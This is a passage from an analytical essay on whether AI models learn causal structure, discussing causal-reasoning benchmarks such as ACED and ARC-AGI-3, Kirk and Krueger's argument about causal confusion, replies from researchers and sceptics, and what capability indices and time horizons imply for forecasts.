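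The explanations are a stricter test. Agents had to name the signal that marks the hidden cause, the signals that merely correlate with the output, and the direction in which each effective control works. Astra both fixed the system and explained it in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Opus 5.5 in 17%. The results are noisy, with Sol scoring 43%, 22% and 31% in three runs on the same systems. Across all 12 models, only 55% of working fixes came with a correct explanation, so agents often fixed systems they did not explain correctly.

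Chen and colleagues also traced where each investigation stopped. Both GPT models tested the right controls in the right direction in nearly 90% of cases, but ran a working fix in only about half. When they didn't, they had usually missed a second control or the right dose. Opus 5.5 got the direction right in only 44% of cases. Agents that had run a working fix almost always recommended it.

In another part of the benchmark, the model is told what to find out, such as which treatment helps without harming a protected group. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered up to 90% of these questions correctly, but its recommendations fixed only 2% of the failing systems. Like GPT-4 in the conversation about the toy shop, it could answer a causal question somebody else had posed but was poor at deciding what to ask.

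### Games without instructions

ARC Prize, a foundation that runs AI benchmarks, launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of 135 small games without instructions, so the player has to find out what each button does and what the goal is. Later levels add new rules or require the player to use old ones differently. The score compares how many actions a model takes with how many people take. In the benchmark's first weeks, every leading model scored below 1%.

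In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 runs by the two models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The most common failure was identifying what an action did without working out how the game worked. In one game, Opus 4.7 identified by its fourth move that one button turned a container, and by its sixth that another poured or dipped paint. But it never inferred that it should turn the container to match the target and then dip it.

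The models also mistook the games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated a puzzle about key combinations as Breakout, an arcade game with a paddle and a ball. In another game, Opus 4.7 completed a level in 37 moves while working from the false assumption that clicking teleported its character. The next level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but the model kept clicking. A system that had learned causal structure should not have failed this way when the task changed.

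The diagnosis relied on the models' written reasoning, which may not show how they chose their moves. Coding agents first reviewed the records, and people then checked the findings. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) added another objection. ARC Prize's standard harness, the program that connects a model to the games, discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and eventually dropped its earliest moves too. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old moves raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

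OpenAI has an obvious interest in this explanation, but other evidence supports it. *Reason to Play* (2026) gave eight models records of their moves in unfamiliar games without their earlier reasoning, and the models solved only 13% to 31% of levels. With the reasoning included, several models solved more than 80% of levels in two of the games. The models therefore probably failed partly because they could not remember what they had already worked out about a game. In *ACED*, giving Astra its full history raised the share of systems it fixed and explained from 41% to 56%.

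On ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. Better memory settings cannot explain this gain, because both models used the same harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that preserves its reasoning. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% on that harness, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

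ARC Prize observed Astra turning unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and keeping track of them in its own shorthand. This is close to what the earlier models had failed to do. In May, The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* described the 160 runs as fitting the criticism that AI systems rely on correlations instead of building causal world models. Four months later, that criticism no longer described the best model's play well. OpenAI may have trained Astra on similar games, which would make these games less unfamiliar than they look, but Astra still had to discover the rules of each private game by playing it.

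Astra's much lower score on *ACED* suggests that its ability doesn't extend to the conditions under which scientists need careful experiments. In the systems where Astra fails, the results are noisy, some causes are hidden, and the available records may be a biased selection. An ARC-AGI-3 game, by contrast, responds to a button at once, and the player can press it again to check.

### Discovering and being told

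In real science, it can be hard to establish that a model discovered anything. For example, a company might announce that its model helped discover a new enzyme system, and a research group might reply that it had already studied the system and shared its findings with the model.

Both accounts could be true. The model might have reached the result from other evidence, used the group's findings as a clue, or mostly restated them, and the result would look the same in each case. In the artificial worlds, researchers know exactly what a model has been told, but here they would have to reconstruct that from training data and conversation records.

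A rerun would be more informative than either side's recollection. The company could give the same raw data and tools to a version of the model that had no access to the group's findings, and see whether it picked out the same enzymes and proposed experiments that would confirm what those enzymes do.

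## What the question implies for forecasts of AI capability

Forecasters often predict AI capabilities by extending a trend in test scores, which assumes that whatever produced past gains will keep working on new problems. If networks trained on text have learned causal language without causal structure, their scores could keep rising on problems people have written about but barely rise on others. Robert Kirk and David Krueger, two AI safety researchers, made a similar argument in 2022.

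### Kirk and Krueger's argument

Their target was the idea that developers could reach general intelligence mainly by training larger networks on more data. The data would be a fixed collection, the network would learn to minimise its average prediction error, and a much smaller amount of fine-tuning would follow. The argument runs as follows:

1. The training data contain correlations that do not come from one variable causing another, and some of the real causes are missing from the data.
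2. These correlations help to predict the data, so a network that minimises its average error will use them, however much data it has.
3. People will use the network to make decisions, although it learned only to predict.
4. The network's own actions will create situations in which the correlations no longer hold.
5. It will then make mistakes, unless fine-tuning has corrected what it learned first.

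Kirk and Krueger considered the last step the most important and the least certain. They thought causal confusion was likely to prevent networks from reasoning with human concepts, but less likely to prevent them from becoming highly competent.

### Shorts, ice cream and sunshine

In one example, someone wears shorts and buys ice cream when the sun is out. The network's data include the clothes and the purchases but not the weather.

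Suppose, with invented numbers, that only sunshine affects whether people buy ice cream. They buy it on 80% of sunny days and 10% of cloudy days, and wear shorts on 90% of sunny days and 10% of cloudy days. In a southern town half the days are sunny, and in a northern town a tenth are. On days when people in the south wear shorts, it is sunny 90% of the time, so they buy ice cream on 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 10% = 73% of those days. In the north, only half the days when people wear shorts are sunny, so they buy ice cream on 45% of them.

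| Chance of buying ice cream | South | North | Equal data from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| On days when people choose shorts | 73% | 45% | 66% |
| On days when they don't | 17% | 11% | 13% |
| If someone makes everybody wear shorts | 45% | 17% | 31% |

A network trained on both towns will predict 66% when it sees shorts, which is wrong in both. Data from a third town would change the average without making it right anywhere. If the records name the town, the network can learn to predict the correct figures, 73% in one and 45% in the other.

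But an ice-cream seller considering giving away free shorts needs the bottom row. Free shorts wouldn't increase ice-cream sales, though the network's figures suggest that they would increase them a lot. Naming the towns doesn't correct this. It does show that the link between shorts and ice cream varies from place to place, which is a clue that another factor is involved, but ordinary training doesn't reward a network for finding that factor.

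Kirk and Krueger conflate these two failures. Their formula also weights the two kinds of weather by how common they are overall, rather than on days when people wear shorts. For the southern town, it gives 45%, which is the result of handing out shorts, instead of 73%. Their conclusion still holds, because both numbers depend on the climate.

Shorts are useful evidence, and anyone indoors who sees a neighbour wearing them should expect good ice-cream sales. A network with the right causal model would predict 73% when people in the south choose shorts and 45% when a seller hands them out, so step 2 of the argument is a problem only if the network gives the same answer in both cases.

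Kirk and Krueger concluded that forecasts based on scaling become unreliable. The network's error in predicting ice cream from clothes would fall smoothly as it trained, and a forecaster could extend that curve accurately without learning anything about free shorts. They also concluded that everything becomes more uncertain, which is a weaker claim than saying progress will stop.

The second implication is that capability could rise suddenly. If developers found a fix, such as fine-tuning a model on the results of its own actions, the model might become competent in many new situations at about the same time. This could happen quickly if the network already represented the sun and only had to learn when to use that representation.

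### Replies to the argument

Owain Evans, another AI safety researcher, replied that text teaches both causal facts, such as that the moon causes tides, and causal method, such as that correlation is not causation and that causes come before effects. A network that had learned both could make reasonable guesses about what would happen when it started to act, and reinforcement learning could improve those guesses. He added that most of his own causal knowledge came from books and papers, not from controlled experiments. When a reader objected that babies learn about causes by dropping things, Evans answered that this teaches basic physics better than uncertain relations among three or more variables, which people get wrong all the time unless they have been trained.

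A network that had read about seaside shops could therefore advise the ice-cream seller not to bother with shorts. Krueger replied that Evans's claim could be about either a model's behaviour or what happens inside the network. On behaviour, he agreed that models would probably learn to imitate the way people discuss causes, and that this takes some causal reasoning, but he doubted that they would do it robustly. On what happens inside the network, a model could explain confounding perfectly when asked and still order too much ice cream because the sales records showed a lot of shorts. Krueger labelled the hope that stated knowledge would fix this "deep learning is magic", though he found it plausible and wanted to see a demonstration.

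Krueger's distinction is a good one, and later experiments have partly met his request. Lampinen and colleagues' agents chose objects according to the explanations they had learned to predict, so what they learned to state influenced their actions. But those agents were small and were given an explanation for each case. Nobody has shown that training a large model on a statistics textbook changes how it uses correlations in tasks that don't mention statistics.

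Another reply is that a network may infer the hidden variable. A commenter on *OOD misgeneralisation is unlikely to be a direct x-risk from superintelligence* ("OOD" means out of distribution, and "x-risk" means a risk to humanity's survival) argued that a deep network trained on text about shorts, sunscreen and ice cream could infer that something makes all of them more common, as Mendel inferred factors of inheritance that he couldn't see. A co-author of the post answered that Mendel needed to intervene to find those factors, and that a network trained on fixed data can't determine which of its hypotheses about hidden variables is right.

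Context helps more when the clues are better. Suppose the records for the southern town also mention sunglasses, which people wear on 95% of sunny days and 5% of cloudy ones. Without this clue, the chance of ice cream is 56 percentage points higher on days with shorts. Among days with sunglasses, the chance is 80% with shorts and 58% without, a gap of 22 points, and the gap is the same among days without sunglasses. One good clue therefore removes more than half of the false effect. Several clues would remove most of it, and a sentence stating the weather would remove all of it. Text often states such things, so this reply works better for language models than for networks trained on bare tables, though it works worst for causes that nobody knew to write down.

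Other commenters hoped that compression would solve the problem, because a larger network finds simpler explanations for its data and should discard shallow patterns in favour of real causes. But when the data don't include the weather, shorts still help to predict ice cream sales, and a network that ignored them would compress the data less well. It would compress best by learning both that the sun causes sales and that shorts are a sign of sun. Compression may well lead it to learn both, but it doesn't train the network to distinguish shorts people chose to wear from shorts they were given for free.

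The last reply is that an agent generates the missing data. If it gives shorts to 50 randomly chosen people in the southern town, about 23 will buy ice cream, rather than the 36 or 37 the network predicted, and that difference is enough to expose the error. But if the agent hands out shorts only when customers ask for them, most of those days will be sunny and the results will seem to confirm the mistaken prediction.

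### Which premises still hold

Kirk and Krueger's description of training is out of date, since developers now add a great deal of reinforcement learning. Kirk and Krueger listed such training as a possible remedy but worried that it would be dangerous and slow in the real world. Training in software that developers can reset avoids both problems. The description therefore no longer fits programming and games, but it largely holds for medicine and economic policy, where models still learn mostly from text about what other people did.

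The claim that networks pick up misleading correlations has held up well. Xun's small transformers often followed a correlation even when their prompts also contained experiments that contradicted it. Larger networks may be less prone to this, as the behaviour-cloning study of video games weakly suggests.

The premise that people would use these networks to act was partly a prediction in 2022, and it has come true. Agents meet situations that their own actions created. But they can also read the results of those actions and change their approach during a task, without further training, and Kirk and Krueger make little allowance for this in their argument.

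The hardest premise to judge is still whether later training corrects the confusion. On *ACED*'s failing production systems, GPT-6 Astra did little better than a short script that followed correlations. Reinforcement learning may have reduced models' difficulty with hidden causes, but it has evidently not removed it.

### What each view predicts

Besides the two original hypotheses, a third is possible, in which a model has learned causal structure in some subjects but not in others. A forecaster would expect different capabilities under each of the three.

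| | Causal language only | Structure in familiar domains | General causal learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New science | Restates and recombines explanations that people have published | Finds new consequences of known mechanisms, but seldom a new mechanism | Proposes mechanisms that nobody has described, and experiments that would test them |
| Unfamiliar environments | Does well only if they resemble something in the training text | Does well if they resemble its training environments, and badly where causes are hidden in new ways | Improves quickly in any system on which it can experiment |
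| Reworded problems | Loses accuracy when familiar words disappear | Copes with new words, but not with the same structure in an unfamiliar subject | Copes with both |
| Returns to scale | Gains wherever people have written more, and almost none elsewhere | Gains one domain at a time, as developers add training for it | Gains in one domain carry over to others |

The row on rewording no longer distinguishes the views as well as it did. GPT-5.5 scores about the same on CLadder when the questions use invented words, which counts against the view in the first column. But those questions state the whole causal graph, so the views in the other two columns both predict this result.

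Unfamiliar environments are more informative. *Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025) suggests that people generalise and learn quickly in new domains because they think in terms of cause and effect, and describes this as an area where machine learning is weak. In July 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether a model improves with repeated attempts. It reported that AI struggles to learn from experience. GPT-6 Astra, released two months later, learned the rules of most ARC-AGI-3 games by playing them but did only moderately well on *ACED*. That mixture best fits the middle column, though it could also be a stage on the way to the third.

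A direct test of the last row would be to measure a model's skill at something remote from software, such as working out why a chemical process fails, before and after training it heavily on software experiments. According to the middle column, that skill should change little. Developers could run this comparison more easily than outsiders because they have the earlier versions of their models.

### Sceptical claims and the record

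Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, wrote in *The New Yorker* in December 2012 that its techniques "lack ways of representing causal relationships (such as between diseases and their symptoms)". He added that they had no obvious way to perform logical inferences. In 2026, he quoted this passage in *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed* as a warning that had proved correct.

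The claim was a reasonable description of the networks of 2012, but it is false about what networks can represent, as Xia and colleagues' proof and Butkus and Kriegeskorte's transformer show. The part about logic looks even weaker now, because AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, as Zahavy, himself a sceptic, notes in *LLMs can't jump* (2026). That result also bears on Krueger's doubt, in his exchange with Evans, that GPT-3's success at word problems was a sign of robust mathematics. But the later systems learned by more than imitating text, so Krueger may still have been right to doubt scaling alone.

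Marcus has more recently claimed that reasoning remains a core problem, citing a review by Caltech and Stanford researchers of models' reasoning failures. A catalogue of failures shows which mistakes models have made, but to know whether the problem is shrinking, we need the rate at which successive models make them. He is right that artificial general intelligence has not arrived, but many deficits could explain that.

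Marcus counts Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, among his fellow sceptics. *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (Alliancy, September 2026) quotes him as calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. LeCun thinks machines need internal world models to reason about physical reality. His claim is about what language models can eventually achieve and sets no date, so no benchmark result so far can refute it. It also depends on what counts as a language model. If one trained on simulated environments eventually reached human level, LeCun could fairly say that the simulations had supplied the world model.

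Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind makes a more precise claim, about science. He borrows a division of reasoning into three kinds from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, and the barometer can illustrate them:

- Induction infers a rule from cases. Storms have usually followed low readings, so a low reading means a storm is likely.
- Deduction applies a rule to a case. The reading is low, so a storm is likely.
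- Abduction invents an explanation for something surprising. A storm came and the reading was high, so perhaps the needle was stuck.

Zahavy argues that language models have mastered induction and are rapidly mastering deduction, but are structurally incapable of the abductive "jump" to new axioms, the starting assumptions of a theory. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* explains that, in his view, models can do a simpler kind of abduction, choosing the likeliest of several known explanations as a doctor does, but can't invent a cause for which no words yet exist.

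Zahavy's case study is Einstein's theory of general relativity. When Einstein began, Newton's law of gravity fitted almost every measurement, and astronomers attributed the one known anomaly, a small drift in Mercury's orbit, to an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost no error to reduce. Einstein imagined an observer falling from a roof, who would feel no gravity, and a physicist in a lift accelerating through empty space, who would see dropped objects fall as they do on Earth. He concluded that acceleration and gravity are locally equivalent. Zahavy thinks a modern language model could plausibly have derived the rest of the theory from Einstein's assumptions, but could not have come up with them. He proposes giving models simulated worlds in which they can intervene, for example by cutting the lift's cable.

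The argument about errors confuses training with use. Training on astronomical data would have done little to change a network's weights, but a trained model can propose a hypothesis without changing its weights. It would only need something to prompt the search, and Zahavy himself says that an AI could plausibly have noticed that Newton's absolute time conflicts with Maxwell's theory of light. He even classes proposing a field theory of gravity, modelled on Maxwell's, as deduction. But he defines deduction as guaranteeing its conclusion, and Maxwell's equations don't guarantee that gravity works the same way, so a model that could make that proposal could already make a small jump.

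Zahavy's claim that the jump requires physical experience rests on Einstein's recollections of how he thought, and Nisbett and Wilson's review gives some reason to be careful with such reports. The simulation would not have been enough anyway, because in Newton's theory, too, objects fall alike in an accelerating lift and in a gravitational field. Einstein's contribution was to treat this as a principle instead of a coincidence, a step one can state in words. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) likewise concludes that having a body may be enough for this kind of insight but doesn't seem necessary in every case. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) asks Zahavy's question about mathematics, which also needs new concepts but where physical experience is less help.

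Experiments have tested only part of the claim. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) tested whether models abandon a standard answer when the stated constraints rule it out. Three commercial models gave the standard answer in 106 of 108 ordinary cases and the correct alternative in 159 of 162 constrained ones. Because the test supplied the constraints, it leaves open whether a model would have thought of them itself. According to *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, Sun and Saparov (2025) found that models produced reasonable explanations in simple artificial worlds but did much worse as the worlds became more complex. In *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire*, Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann (2026) still describe models' ability to infer hidden explanations as poorly understood.

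*The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) calls Zahavy's limit debated because AI systems such as Google's Co-Scientist have generated hypotheses whose predictions laboratories later confirmed in selected cases. Those successes are evidence against the language-only column of the table if the hypotheses were not already in the training data. They are weak evidence against Zahavy, because a useful hypothesis in biology seldom needs new axioms. For the same reason, his claim has limited implications for forecasts. Even if he is right, a model that never invents a new physics could find drugs, design materials and explain most of the puzzles scientists work on.

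Zahavy's example also can't be tested with present models, because they were all trained on text about general relativity. A fair test would need a model trained only on text from before 1907, and there may be too little such text to train a capable one.

### What rising scores can show

The Epoch Capabilities Index is one of the two best-known measures of the overall trend. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that it combines nearly 40 benchmarks, so that it can compare models that took different tests. A model counts as more capable if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as more difficult if capable models do badly on it. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark, which one can write as

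expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the steepness of its curve. For an imaginary benchmark with D = 150 and a = 0.1, a model at 143 should score 33% and a model at 167 should score 85%. Those are roughly the index values of OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, and GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026. Epoch AI reports that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year among models that don't reason before answering.

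The index summarizes each model in a single number. If a model were excellent at everything except finding hidden causes, and only one benchmark in 40 tested for that, its index score would barely drop. A forecaster who wants to detect a causal deficit has to find the benchmarks on which a model scores lower than expected and examine what they have in common.

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes with a given probability. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the values in METR's data file on 6 October 2026, including these:

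| Model | Released | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |

An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR has published no value for GPT-6 Astra. The estimates also depend on which tasks METR includes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that a larger set of tasks raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55%, cut that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%, and shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

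A model's horizon can keep growing while its causal deficit stays the same. Suppose 15% of tasks depend on finding a hidden cause, and a model fails all of them. It then has to complete 59% of the other tasks to reach 50% overall, and 94% of them to reach 80%. The deficit would therefore have little effect on the 50% horizon and a large effect on the 80% horizon. That would produce the wide gap between the two columns in the table, but so would random slips. METR could distinguish between these explanations by checking whether the failures on short tasks have a common cause.

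A forecast that models would stay below some score is wrong once they pass it, regardless of how they do it. Forecasts of slow progress can be wrong in the same way. One group used data up to April 2026 to predict that models' 50% time horizon without written reasoning could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, with clear gains on several kinds of task, including causal reasoning. The estimate is rough because Astra nearly exhausted the group's tasks, but even its lower limit of 8 minutes exceeds the 7 minutes predicted for 2028.

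This supports Kirk and Krueger's warning that extrapolations are unreliable, although progress was faster than extrapolated, not slower. The evidence for the sudden jump they describe is less clear. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in the best index score became 90% faster in April 2024, and links this loosely to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. This was a change in the growth rate rather than a sudden jump in scores, and it came five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Astra's gain on ARC-AGI-3 looks more like a jump, but training on similar games could have contributed to it without fixing any causal confusion.

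A real deficit could also slow progress without stopping it. Suppose an AI does 85% of the work of a research project almost instantly, and people have to do the remaining 15%, which consists of finding hidden causes. The project then takes about 15% as long as before, so research goes about 6.7 times as fast, and improving the AI's other skills can't raise that limit. Halving the human share would double the limit to about 13 times. If developers removed the human share entirely, the project's speed would depend on other things, such as how long the experiments take.
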